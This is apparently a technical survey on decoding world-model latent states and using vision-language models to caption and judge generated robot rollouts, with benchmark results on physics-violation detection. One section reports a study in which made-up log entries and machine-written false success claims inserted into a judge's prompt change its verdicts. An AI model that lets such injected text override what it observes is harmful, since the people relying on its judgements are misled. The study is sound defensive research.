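The simplest check is to encode a real image, decode the result and compare it with the original. The V-JEPA 2 team did this for a video of a robot moving a cup, and also compared the real frames with a decoded rollout of the same actions. The reconstructions showed the parts of the scene that the robot needed. In the last frame of the rollout, the cup was slightly lower than in the real video, which the team attributes to errors that accumulated in the world model.

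The error is most likely in the predicted state, since the decoder could draw the cup properly from a real image. But reconstructing a real image can't prove this, because the decoder might misplace the cup only when given a predicted state. The check is more informative when it fails. If the handle is missing even from the reconstruction of a real image, a reader can't conclude anything from its absence in a rollout.

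An observer can use a generative decoder to produce several different pictures from the same latent state. Bordes and colleagues reason that the latent state encodes whatever all the pictures share, but not what varies greatly between them. They used this to compare recognition networks. For networks trained with human labels, the background and the style of the object changed from picture to picture, which suggests that their latent states had lost this information. Networks trained without labels kept more of it.

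Several pictures are needed because a few will often agree by chance. If the latent state leaves open whether the handle points left or right, and the decoder picks each side half the time, five pictures will all agree in one case out of 16. A detail can also recur because of the decoder's training. If every cup in the training images had a handle, every picture will show a handle, whether or not the latent state encodes one. Decoding the latent states of other scenes can help reveal this. Comparing pictures is useless if the decoder has no randomness, because it draws the same picture every time.

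A further check is to encode the decoded frame again and measure how far the result is from the original latent state:

$$d = \lVert E(D(\hat z)) - \hat z \rVert$$

If encoding a decoded frame gives a latent state far from the original, either the frame does not correspond to the original state or the encoder is unreliable on decoded frames. Bordes and colleagues ran a version of this check on 50,000 images. They generated pictures from each image's code, encoded the pictures, and searched the collection for the nearest code, which was nearly always the original.

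A small distance does not show that every detail in the frame is correct. If the encoder ignores the handle, frames with and without one will have the same code, and both will pass. Invented details that the encoder ignores will pass too. Decoding the same latent state several times is a better way to find them, because they should vary between frames.

A small re-encoding distance also does not show that the latent state is normal. Lei and colleagues decoded and re-encoded 10,000 codes from real photographs and 10,000 generated codes. Re-encoding changed the real codes by 1.7% and the generated ones by 1.6%, measured by squared distance. A detector based on this change could not tell the two kinds apart. A small network that examined the codes directly ranked a random generated code as more likely to be generated than a random real one 96% of the time. The generated codes were individually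 plausible but occurred in the wrong proportions. By analogy, a world model that predicts a successful grasp far too often could pass the re-encoding check on every frame.

Dreamer's latent state includes a memory of earlier images that no encoder could recover from one frame. An observer can supply the original memory and compare only the code for the current moment, but this leaves the memory unchecked.

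### World models without decoders

Some world models never learn to represent images. MuZero, a game-playing program, plans by searching through latent states that are trained to predict only the reward, the value (the score the program expects from there on) and the best next move. Two scenes that look different can share a latent state if these predictions are the same for both. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) studied a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill, and found that the program's latent states were grouped by their value and by how easily one leads to another.

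Turning MuZero's plans into pictures requires an added network. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games. They decoded the latent states of real positions and of positions predicted up to 20 moves ahead. In the board games, the decoded stones were mostly right for a few moves and became blurry later. In the Atari games, small moving objects were often blurred or missing, and more so the further ahead the model predicted.

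In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The decoder failed to draw the ball even from the latent state of a real frame. Yet the program scored 359 points on average, so its latent states must have carried some information about where the ball was going. A captioner given these frames might report that there was no ball, although the plan depended on one. The decoder's loss probably contributes to the omission, since the ball covers only a few pixels. The ball was missing even though Guei and colleagues had given that loss 25 times its usual weight for the video games.

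Adding the decoder barely affected how well the program played. In Breakout, the version without it scored 383, and in the other games the decoder sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise found that training MuZero to reconstruct images left its performance relatively unchanged but made its model more faithful to the environment. The pictures therefore show the latent states of a modified program, and those states may contain visual information that the original would have discarded.

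Fitting a decoder to a trained MuZero would leave the model unchanged. However, if MuZero did not need a cup's colour for its predictions, its latent state may not distinguish a red cup from a blue one. A decoder trained with squared error will then draw a purple cup, and a generative decoder will pick a colour. A viewer could not tell from either picture that the colour was missing from the latent state.

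Agent developers have good reasons to leave out the decoder. Morihira and colleagues' version of Dreamer trains 1.59 times faster than the original, and *MuDreamer* copes better with distracting backgrounds. *ActField* (2026) notes that JEPA world models, which include V-JEPA 2-AC, can predict and plan without a decoder. Anyone who wants to caption the predictions of such agents has to build and check a decoder separately. Even a decoder that passes every check shows only what can be recovered from the latent states, which may differ from what the agent uses when it acts.

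## How a vision-language model turns the frames into text

After the decoder renders an imagined rollout, a developer chooses which frames the VLM receives, from which cameras, and with what question. Each choice limits what the text can report. VLMs also misread much ordinary robot footage, so there is little reason to expect them to describe imagined footage reliably.

### Choosing frames and views

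Most developers give the VLM evenly spaced frames, because every extra image costs computation. This can skip a short event. If the frames are $g$ seconds apart and a contact lasts $d$ seconds, starting at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

$$P = \min(1,\ d/g).$$

Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, had VLMs judge simulated robots that were trying to pick an object out of clutter. An attempt could last 300 steps of 66 milliseconds, or 19.8 seconds, and the VLM received eight frames from it. If a finger touches a cup for half a second in an attempt of that length, the frames will probably miss it:

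| Frames from a 19.8-second clip | Gap between frames | Chance of showing a half-second contact |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.83 s | 18% |
| 12 | 1.80 s | 28% |
| 32 | 0.64 s | 78% |
| 81 | 0.25 s | 100% |

One frame of contact may not be enough, because it cannot show whether the cup moves with the gripper. Showing that movement takes two frames within the half second, which are guaranteed only in the last row.

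Short clips avoid the problem. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026) send the VLM all 81 frames of each 5.4-second generated clip. At 15 frames per second, a half-second contact appears in seven or eight frames.

For longer rollouts, an observer who knows the planned commands can add frames around the moment the gripper closes. Evenly spaced frames are still needed, because the arm can knock over a cup at a moment the commands don't indicate. Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, use the gripper's opening and closing to select clips for training their world model, but they give their judge 32 evenly spaced frames.

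A second camera helps when the gripper hides the handle from the first. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trains a judge that takes ten frames from an attempt and, where other cameras exist, the final frame from each. In an imagined rollout, the world model has to predict the extra views too, and they may contradict each other. If the cup is in the gripper in one view and on the table in another, a caption based on a single view won't show the conflict.

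### From pixels to words

Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, describe the parts of PaliGemma, an open VLM with a common design. An image encoder $v$ turns a picture into a set of feature vectors. A matrix $W$ converts them into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question $q$ and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With $K$ frames, the input $s$ and the probability of an answer $y$ are

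$$s = [\,W v(\hat x_1),\ \dots,\ W v(\hat x_K),\ q\,], \qquad p(y \mid s) = \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid s,\ y_{1:j-1}).$$

Each token depends on the frames, the prompt and everything the model has already written.

The encoder can lose small details, such as a two-pixel gap between finger and handle. If it divides each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, that gap is a small part of one patch. At that patch size, a frame of 512 by 288 pixels, the size Wu and Gao use, becomes 576 patches, and 32 such frames become 18,432.

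Cropping the frames gives the important region more patches. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested VLM judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Cropping the input to the region that determines the outcome raised the best judge's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points without further training. However, cropping a decoded frame can only enlarge what the decoder produced.

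### Open descriptions and fixed questions

The simplest prompt asks the VLM to describe what happens. Wu and Gao used an open-ended prompt like this to caption the recordings they trained their world model on. It asks for 80 to 100 words on the main subject, its movements, the surroundings and the camera angle. Its sample captions describe a girl beside a boat, a cartoon character with cat ears, a giant crocodile and a poster for a television drama. A caption in this style could easily describe the table and the lighting without mentioning whether the gripper touches the cup.

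An omission in an open description is hard to interpret. If the caption does not mention contact, there may have been none, or the VLM may have missed it or left it out. Asking "Is the gripper touching the cup?" gets an explicit answer about contact, but a list of questions covers only what its author anticipated. If a person's hand appears in the predicted frames and nobody asked about hands, the answers will not mention it. A developer can ask for an open description before asking the fixed questions, so that the questions do not influence the description.

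When a program has to read the answer, developers usually ask for JSON, a text format with named fields. Wu and Gao's judge, GPT-5, returns a success flag, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason, in that order.

### Cause before verdict

Alzayer and colleagues designed a more elaborate format for video that may be inaccurate. They adapted a general video generator into a world model, which takes a clip of the robot's planned motion on a grey background and fills in how the scene responds. For planning, a policy proposes ten motions from the same starting scene, the world model generates a clip of each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro evaluates the clips.

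The generated clips tend to overstate how often the robot succeeds. When people scored clips of simulated tasks, the policies' success rates correlated closely with those in the simulator (r = 0.982) but were consistently higher.

The instructions to Gemini therefore warn that the video may show the goal being reached without the robot causing it. They name three artefacts that must not count towards success:

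- ghost contact, where an object moves although the gripper is only near it;
- coasting, where an object continues towards the goal after the gripper has stopped or pulled away;
- frame jumps, where the goal state appears straight after a visual break.

Gemini then fills in five fields in a fixed order:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Cause | Whether the robot caused the outcome, and the mechanism, such as "pushed", "grasped", "teleported" or "autonomous" (the object moved by itself) |
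| Success | Yes or no, with a confidence |
| Contact | Whether the gripper touched the target |
| Realism | A score from 1 to 5 and a list of faults |
| Summary | Free text |

The order matters because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Suppose the last frame shows the cup on the shelf, but the gripper never touched it. A judge that fills in the success field first may answer yes based on the last frame. It is then likely to write an explanation that fits, such as "the robot placed the cup on the shelf". If the cause comes first, Gemini has to write the mechanism before the verdict. Once it has written "autonomous", a yes would contradict both its own text and the rule that the robot must have caused the outcome.

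This order does not help if Gemini detects a grasp that never happened, because the verdict will be based on that mistake. Gemini can also reason before it writes any field, so it may already have reached a verdict by then. Alzayer and colleagues explain why they chose this order but do not compare it with the reverse.

Some of the instructions suit only certain tasks. For example, the instruction that the simulated environment has no momentum is reasonable for closing a toaster door, but it would turn a correct prediction into a failure if the task were to roll a ball into a goal.

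### How well VLMs read footage that no model generated

Wu and Gao tested GPT-5 on 100 clips of real robots, half of which people had labelled as successes. GPT-5's label matched the human label on 78 clips. It correctly labelled 45 of the 50 failures (a specificity of 0.90) but only 33 of the 50 successes (a recall of 0.66).

Wu and Gao conclude that GPT-5 under-reports success, but this depends on how often the robot succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$ and the error rates stay the same, the judge will report a rate of

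$$0.66\,p + 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.56\,p.$$

For a robot that succeeds half the time, this gives 38%, which is too low. For one that succeeds 10% of the time, it gives 15.6%, which is too high. Most of the reported successes in that case would be failures. The two errors cancel at a success rate of about 23%.

Navasardyan and colleagues compared 13 judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a judge labels correctly. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The judges were nearly perfect when the visible movement of an object decided the outcome, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, and more reasoning did not fix this.

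The models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose VLM except the smallest. Such training can still work on a familiar robot. After training on 52,598 records, Chen's judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from one model of robot arm. However, it outputs only a probability of success, not a description.

A description has to get more details right than a success-or-failure verdict does. Guru and colleagues asked VLMs to sort 611 simulator-rendered videos into five categories: success, a failed grasp of the right object, a collision with clutter, contact with the wrong object, and no contact with any object. Besides the eight frames, the VLM received a picture with the target marked. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest average score, 51.6%. The highest score for any VLM on a single robot policy's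 videos was 63.1%. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 29%.

Many of the errors involved contact. In 177 videos, the gripper touched no graspable object. Gemini 3.1 reported contact in 90 of them and labelled 22 as successful grasps. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 often made the opposite mistake, classifying 62 of the 92 successful grasps as failed. The wide gaps between frames may contribute to both errors, since the VLM has to guess what happened in between.

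Gemini 3.1 chose the right category only 51% of the time, but if the four kinds of failure are merged into one, its answers identify 84% of the successes and 78% of the failures. Much of the difficulty is therefore in the details that make a caption useful, such as which object the gripper touched. The merged answers are still not very reliable, since successes were rare and 116 of the 193 videos that Gemini 3.1 marked as successful were failures.

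### Why narrow questions do better

Berg and colleagues obtained much higher accuracy with a robotics version of Gemini. Their world model answers questions about the future, such as "Is the red cube grasped by the robot?", without generating pictures first. Training it requires many questions with correct answers, so they tested whether Gemini could supply the answers from images. They asked each question several times and took the most common answer. Gemini's answers were correct 90% of the time on a simulated table of coloured blocks, 92% on simulated cube-handling tasks and 87% on a small hand-labelled set of real robot recordings.

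In the cube-handling tasks, Gemini's accuracy varied with the question. It was always right about whether the robot had grasped a cube, and it was right 97% of the time about whether two blocks were touching, but only 75% of the time about whether one block had come closer to another.

One reason for the gap between the two studies is that a diagnosis combines several narrow answers. Guru and colleagues' categories require up to four:

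- Did the gripper touch anything?
- Was it the target?
- Did the fingers close around it?
- Did another object get in the way?

If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four will be right only 66% of the time. For the mix of outcomes in Guru and colleagues' videos, overall accuracy would then be about 78%. The best VLM averaged 51.6%, so the number of questions explains only part of the gap.

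The scenes probably account for much of the rest. Berg and colleagues' simulated images show a few brightly coloured blocks, and the question names the ones that matter. Guru and colleagues' VLMs had to find the target among similar objects and follow it through eight frames. Taking the most common of several answers also removes some random errors, but not mistakes the VLM makes every time.

### When text beside the frames leaks into the description

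A judge needs the task instruction to decide whether the task succeeded, but a captioner can work without it. If the instruction says the robot should lift the cup by the handle, and the frames are too blurred to show the grip, a captioner given the instruction may reasonably guess "by the handle". A reader of the caption cannot tell that this detail came from the instruction and not the frames. Wu and Gao give their judge the instruction but withhold the caption they used to generate the video.

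Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, measured how much one sentence in the prompt can change a VLM's verdict. They selected 240 short segments of robot manipulation, half in which the robot was making progress and half in which it was losing progress, according to human labels. Three VLMs classified each segment from up to 12 frames. In some trials, the prompt also included a made-up log entry describing the robot as advancing the task. In others, it included a neutral sentence of similar length about how the camera had recorded the frames.

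A VLM might get the right answer without following the motion. In the sample, 97 of the 120 segments with progress came from the start of an episode, but only 3 of the 120 without progress did, so a VLM could guess the answer from the opening scene. Zhao and Yang therefore also showed each VLM the frames in reverse. For their main comparison, they kept only the segments where the VLM correctly reported a loss of progress and switched its answer when the frames were reversed.

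| VLM | Segments kept | Verdicts changed by the false log | Verdicts changed by the neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |

The result for Gemini is the weakest. Asking it again with no log changed 6 of the 95 verdicts, and on the 56 segments that all three VLMs had read correctly, the effect of the log nearly disappeared. False logs in the other direction, in which the robot was losing progress, had a larger effect on all three VLMs.

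Zhao and Yang also had another language model write, for each task, eight claims that the robot had finished it. For each segment, they picked the first claim that changed the VLM's verdict, then asked the VLM again to confirm the change. These claims misled Qwen on 37 of 73 segments, compared with 7 for unrelated log entries chosen the same way. In 29 of the 37 cases, the last frame visibly contradicted the claim. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini.

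The most effective remedy was a sentence warning that the log might be inaccurate and that the VLM should judge from the frames. With it, the false progress log changed only 1 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 verdicts instead of 32. For the other two VLMs, Zhao and Yang compared three changes to the prompt, using logs that contradicted the human label:

| Prompt | Gemini, progress lost | Gemini, progress made | Qwen, progress lost | Qwen, progress made |
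|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 83% | 58% | 44% |
| Warn that the log may be wrong | 91% | 94% | 81% | 82% |
| Describe the visible changes first | 77% | 78% | 51% | 61% |
| Describe first, and follow the frames if they conflict with the log | 88% | 90% | 56% | 70% |

The figures show the share of correct verdicts. The last two rows come from a separate run, in which the original prompt scored almost the same. The warning also made the VLMs respond less to accurate logs. Zhao and Yang recommend leaving the log out when the judgement should be based on what is visible.

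Describing the visible changes first gave mixed results and made Qwen worse at recognising lost progress. This is a reason for caution about Alzayer and colleagues' field order, which also relies on the VLM writing down what it saw before giving its verdict, but the two prompts differ too much for the result to be direct evidence against that order.

The study did not cover captions or generated frames, but the same problem could arise when a developer adds the planned commands to a captioner's prompt. Given "close gripper, raise arm", the VLM may write that the gripper lifts the cup even if the decoded frames show the gripper missing it. The caption would then describe the robot's commands instead of the outcome the world model predicted.

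### From real clips to generated ones

Wu and Gao measured how often GPT-5 agrees with people about real clips from one robot platform, using one prompt and 32 frames, and then used the same judge on 455 generated rollouts. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the developers of WorldGym, another video world model, similarly measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on recordings from one robot dataset before applying it to generated rollouts. On FailBench, GPT-4o averaged only 0.69. Accuracy can evidently drop a lot from one set of recordings to another, even when none of the frames are generated.

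Generated clips also contain failures that real ones cannot. A real cup never rises without support, so the 50 real failures could not show whether GPT-5 would reject such a clip. Suppose a fifth of the failed rollouts contain an impossible event of this kind, and the judge accepts half of those as successes. Its specificity would then fall from 0.90 to

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.82.$$

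A poor result on real clips is more informative than a good one. If a VLM cannot tell whether a real gripper is touching a cup, a developer has little reason to trust what it writes about contact in a blurrier, generated scene. The VLM could still do better on some generated clips, which may be shorter or less cluttered than the real ones.

Agreement with real success rates doesn't show that GPT-5 judges generated videos accurately either. The success rates it assigned to seven policies from the generated rollouts differed from the real ones by only 1.73 percentage points on average. But with its recall of 0.66 and specificity of 0.90 on real clips, even videos that matched every real outcome would give a difference that small only for policies that succeed roughly 19% to 27% of the time. For any other policy, either errors in the videos offset GPT-5's judging errors, or its error rates on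 generated video differ from those on real clips. To find out which, people would have to label a sample of the generated rollouts by what the frames show and compare their labels with GPT-5's.

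## Why captioners describe impossible events as normal

In *PhyDetEx*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) showed two VLMs a generated clip of water being poured into a glass bottle. The water level does not rise, and the edge of one vessel passes through another. People notice these faults easily, but when asked whether the motion was realistic, both VLMs answered yes, and one called it "a common and realistic action". In another of the paper's clips, a dolphin hangs in the air above the sea without falling, and two VLMs described it as jumping.

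The faults in these clips are clearly visible, so a hidden gripper or a two-pixel gap can't explain the answers. World models produce similar events when their predictions go wrong.

### Two scores that belong together

In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the ImplausiBench benchmark to measure how often VLMs miss such events. They collected 150 real clips and gave a video generator the first frame of each, with a caption. They kept generating clips from each frame until one contained a clear violation, such as an object floating, vanishing or passing through a solid.

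Each pair of clips shares a question with seven possible answers: three normal outcomes, three impossible ones and "None of the above". The team had language models answer without the video and rewrote the options whenever the wording revealed the answer. In the final version, GPT-4o got 22% right on the generated clips without seeing them, slightly above the 14.3% expected from guessing. On the physics questions of an older benchmark, Impossible Videos, it got 51.2% without the video, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Four of the five options in those questions describe something impossible, which hints at the answer.

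For the main results, the VLMs did not see the options. Each was asked whether the events looked real or implausible, and why, and people checked its description against the clip:

| VLM | Correct on generated clips with a violation | Correct on real clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.7% | 96.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.3% | 98.7% |

A program that called every clip normal without watching it would score very well on the real clips and get none of the violations right. LLaVA-NeXT comes close to this pattern, so its 98.7% on real clips is little evidence that it can recognise normal physics. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, describing 62 of the 150 violations correctly, but it missed or misdescribed the rest.

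In ImplausiBench, all the real clips show normal events and all the generated clips show impossible ones, so a VLM could score well just by recognising the look of generated video. That would not help it caption a world model's predictions, which are all generated.

### Newer models

More recent VLMs do better, but are still unreliable. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 VLMs to rate the physical plausibility of real and generated clips from 1 to 5. It compared their ratings with reference ratings, which were 5 for real clips and existing human ratings from the VideoPhy-2 dataset for generated ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings (1 if both put the clips in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.61 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.57 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.33 for the older GPT-5.2 and 0.02 for the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

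Some of these VLMs still default to one score. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 gave the top score to a disproportionate share of clips, both real and generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended to give the lowest score and did very badly on real clips. So not every VLM tends to call everything normal, but one that rates most clips as abnormal is no more useful to a reader.

A single VLM can also overrate the realism of one clip and underrate that of another. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for generative world models, reports that people gave a frisbee's fall in one clip 1.0 for realism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 5. In another clip, people gave a collision between two steel balls 4.7, but Gemini gave it 1, citing a violation of the conservation of momentum.

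VLMs find it even harder to detect violations without obvious visual damage. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) tested them on scenes with two objects whose motions should be related. For example, two blocks of different mass sliding down identical slopes should reach the bottom together. The team rendered the violations in a physics simulator because generated clips often contain other faults that could give the answer away. Gemini 3 Flash judged 66% of the scenes correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, little better than guessing.

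Open models did no better on IntPhys 2, a set of synthetic clips that test, among other things, whether objects continue to exist when hidden and whether solid objects block each other. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) questioned four recent open VLMs directly. The models scored between 48% and 50%, where guessing gives 50%. They received only one frame per second, so they may have missed brief events. However, LLaVA-OneVision-2, one of the four, called most events plausible whatever the clip showed.

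### Does the VLM lose the motion?

One explanation for these failures is that most VLMs encode each frame separately. No single frame of the hovering dolphin shows anything wrong, so the language model has to compare the feature vectors of several frames to notice the fault. Some designs make this harder by condensing the frames first, such as Video-ChatGPT, which pools the features of 100 frames into summaries before the language model receives them. It described none of ImplausiBench's 150 violations correctly.

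If a VLM ignored motion altogether, the order of the frames would not matter. Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026), in *InfiniteWorld*, tested this with 15,229 questions about simulated clips, in many of which they had altered the physics, for example by making gravity pull upwards. They asked each question without frames, with the frames in order and with the frames shuffled:

| VLM | Text only | Frames in order | Frames shuffled |
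|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.7% | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.4% | 47.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.1% | 32.6% | 32.5% |

Seeing the frames raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 19 points, and shuffling them removed 12 of those points, so this VLM uses their order. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 14 points from the frames and lost only 2 when they were shuffled. It may make little use of order, or it may partly reconstruct the order itself. When Peng and colleagues asked VLMs to put four shuffled frames back in sequence, Qwen3-VL-32B was right 70% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91% of the time.

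Motamed and colleagues tried to supply the missing motion. Their method, TRAVL, adds two attention layers between the image encoder and the language model. An attention layer replaces the vector of each image patch with a weighted average of the vectors of other patches, giving more weight to those it has learned to treat as relevant. One of the layers works within a single frame, where it can help to reveal a deformed or duplicated object. The other works across frames, but only along the paths of moving objects. A tracking program follows points through the clip and sets $M_{ij}=1$ if patches $i$ and $j$ lie on the same path. The new vector for patch $i$ is then

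$$y_i = \sum_{j:\,M_{ij}=1} w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where the network computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$, of length $d$, from the patches. The layer therefore combines a patch on a falling cup with patches that showed the cup at other moments, and leaves out the table behind it.

The team trained these layers on 3,482 clips, about 1,500 of which contained violations. For comparison, it also fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT (trained it further) on the same clips without the new layers, and with only one of them. Besides the open question, each version had to label every clip as plausible or implausible:

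| Version of LLaVA-NeXT | Violations labelled implausible | Violations described correctly | Real clips labelled plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 3.3% | 98.7% |
| Fine-tuned, no new layers | 83.3% | 34.0% | 45.3% |
| Across-frame layer only | 82.7% | 46.0% | 52.0% |
| Within-frame layer only | 84.7% | 42.7% | 53.3% |
| Both layers (TRAVL) | 84.0% | 52.7% | 57.3% |

Most of the change in the labels came from the training clips alone. The across-frame and within-frame layers had similar effects, though the across-frame layer should have helped much more if lost motion were the main problem. Together, the two layers improved the descriptions from 34.0% to 52.7%. Lost motion is therefore probably part of the problem, but it does not explain why the original model called nearly everything plausible.

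Encoding a whole clip at once doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers to detect IntPhys 2's violations from the internal features of several video models, including V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, which process frames jointly. Accuracy ranged from roughly 55% to 68%.

### An assumption learned from real footage

VLMs learn mostly from real footage, in which cups don't vanish and dolphins don't hover. For such footage, "normal" is nearly always the right answer, even when something looks odd. Bayes' rule shows why. Let $V$ mean that a clip contains a violation, $N$ that it is normal, and $x$ the frames:

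$$\frac{P(V\mid x)}{P(N\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid V)}{p(x\mid N)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(N)}$$

Suppose a cup seems to pass through a bottle, and such frames are 20 times as likely to appear when it really does as when the camera angle is misleading. If only one clip in 1,000 contains a violation, the odds of a violation are about 0.02 to 1, so the sensible verdict is "normal". If 30% of clips do, as might happen with a poor world model, the odds rise to $20 \times 0.3/0.7 \approx 8.6$ to 1. The same evidence leads to opposite verdicts because violations are more common in the second case. VLMs need not do this calculation, but training on real footage rewards answers that agree with it.

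Wang, Wang and Zhang tested the role of this assumption by changing the prompt. They used 535 generated clips from Impossible Videos that break physical laws and 650 real clips. One prompt simply asked whether the motion "adheres to the real world". Another added that the video might be generated by AI, and a third that it was. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of impossible clips that the VLM identified and the second is the share of real clips that it accepted:

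| VLM | Told nothing | Told it may be generated | Told it is generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 52.3% / 76.9% | 69.4% / 74.8% | 87.3% / 48.3% |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 65.2% / 78.0% | 81.9% / 60.2% | 90.5% / 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53.1% / 73.9% | 62.4% / 71.9% | 64.9% / 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 46.0% / 94.6% | 52.5% / 86.9% | 60.8% / 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51.2% / 88.5% | 49.7% / 89.1% | 56.1% / 87.1% |

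The frames were identical under all three prompts, yet the larger InternVL model identified 90.5% of the impossible clips when told they were generated and only 65.2% when told nothing. Its explanations also matched human notes on the violations better, averaging 3.8 out of 5 instead of 2.9. Some of that increase comes from identifying more clips, because a VLM that calls a clip realistic has no violation to explain. But a VLM that objected more often without recognising what was wrong would have struggled to explain why. Wang, Wang and Zhang conclude that VLMs have some understanding of physics but tend to assume that a video is real.

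The figures support the second half of this conclusion more strongly than the first. The larger InternVL model averaged 71.6% across the two scores when told nothing and 71.0% when told the clip was generated. The other four models' averages rose by one to four points. So the added sentence mostly made the VLMs more likely to object and only slightly better at telling impossible clips from normal ones, and their knowledge was incomplete with either prompt.

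A developer who captions imagined rollouts can truthfully tell the VLM that the frames are generated, which will probably help it catch more violations. The experiment did not test how many rollouts without violations the VLM would then reject, because all the normal clips were real.

Newer models also seem better at identifying what is wrong with a scene than their plausibility ratings suggest. In one of Peng and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, every clip contained a violation and the VLM had to choose the change that would make the scene possible. GPT-6 Sol was right 88% of the time, although its plausibility ratings agreed only moderately with people's. The two measures are not directly comparable, but choosing a correction may be easier when the question already implies that something is wrong.

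### Expectations that override the image

A VLM generates each word of a description based partly on the words before it. After "water is poured into the bottle", a phrase such as "which slowly fills" is likely, even if the water level stays the same in the frames. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of training on real footage, because the VLM learned such phrases largely from captions of real scenes.

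Zhang and colleagues tested VLMs on images that conflicted with expectations. In one task, the VLM had to say which physical factor, such as gravity or friction, differed from normal conditions on Earth, or that none did. For clips with altered physics, Qwen3.8-27B most often answered that nothing had changed. It made this error less often when shown the frames, but this was still its most common answer. The model kept choosing the answer when the researchers moved it to a different position in the list, so it was not simply favouring one position.

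Generated images may worsen the problem. When Cosmos, a generative video model, redrew the simulated clips from depth maps, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 55.9% to 47.8%. The redrawn clips may have been harder to interpret, or the redrawing may have changed the motion.

The best-supported explanation is the assumption that video is real. Adding a single sentence to the prompt, or training on a few thousand clips, shifted captioners' verdicts by tens of percentage points. Expectations about language and physics probably reinforce that assumption.

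### Training a VLM to object

Fine-tuning can change a VLM's default answer, but often with drawbacks. TRAVL raised the share of violations that LLaVA-NeXT labelled implausible from 10.0% to 84.0%, but lowered the share of real clips that the model accepted from 98.7% to 57.3%. The fine-tuned model correctly described only 52.7% of the violations, so it misdescribed many of those it flagged. TRAVL also depends on tracking points through the video, and Motamed and colleagues note that blur and hidden objects can disrupt this. That may be a problem for decoded latent states, which are often blurry.

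Wang, Wang and Zhang tried to avoid the false alarms by training on matched pairs. They had a language model rewrite captions of real clips so that the physical event became impossible but the rest of the scene stayed the same. A video generator then produced a clip from each new caption. A large VLM, told that the clips were generated, discarded those that did not show the intended violation, which left 2,588 pairs. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on these pairs to give a verdict and an explanation, and called the result PhyDetEx.

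The test set has 500 clips. Half contain violations that video generators produced from ordinary prompts. The other half are normal, but 102 of these are also generated, so a VLM that rejects every generated clip will wrongly reject those 102. Fine-tuning raised the share of violations detected from 57.2% to 75.6% and the share of normal clips accepted from 86.4% to 89.2%.

The improvement depended heavily on the choice of training clips. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 pairs, the VLM detected 98.3% of the violations in Impossible Videos and accepted 70.8% of the real clips. After training on impossible clips alone, it rejected every clip. When unpaired clips replaced part of the training set, the VLM detected only 2.4% of the violations and accepted 99.8% of the real clips. Either score can be close to perfect even when the system is useless, so a developer who fine-tunes a captioner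 needs to check both.

PhyDetEx can also correctly flag a clip as impossible but give the wrong reason. In one clip, a boat stays still in a strong current. PhyDetEx flagged the clip, but its explanation was that the boat was moving upstream without any visible force.

Another approach leaves the VLM unchanged and gives it relevant physical rules. Wang, Hu and colleagues turned TRAVL's training clips into a searchable collection of descriptions, events and rules. For each new clip, the system retrieves three entries with similar events and adds their rules to the prompt, along with typical signs of a violation. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL from 49.9% to 54.0% on IntPhys 2 and from 48.4% to 58.0% on GRASP, a larger set of simulated scenes. LLaVA-OneVision-2, which labels most events plausible, gained very little. The search also relies on a VLM's description of the new clip, so the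 system may retrieve the wrong rules if that VLM describes the hovering dolphin as jumping.

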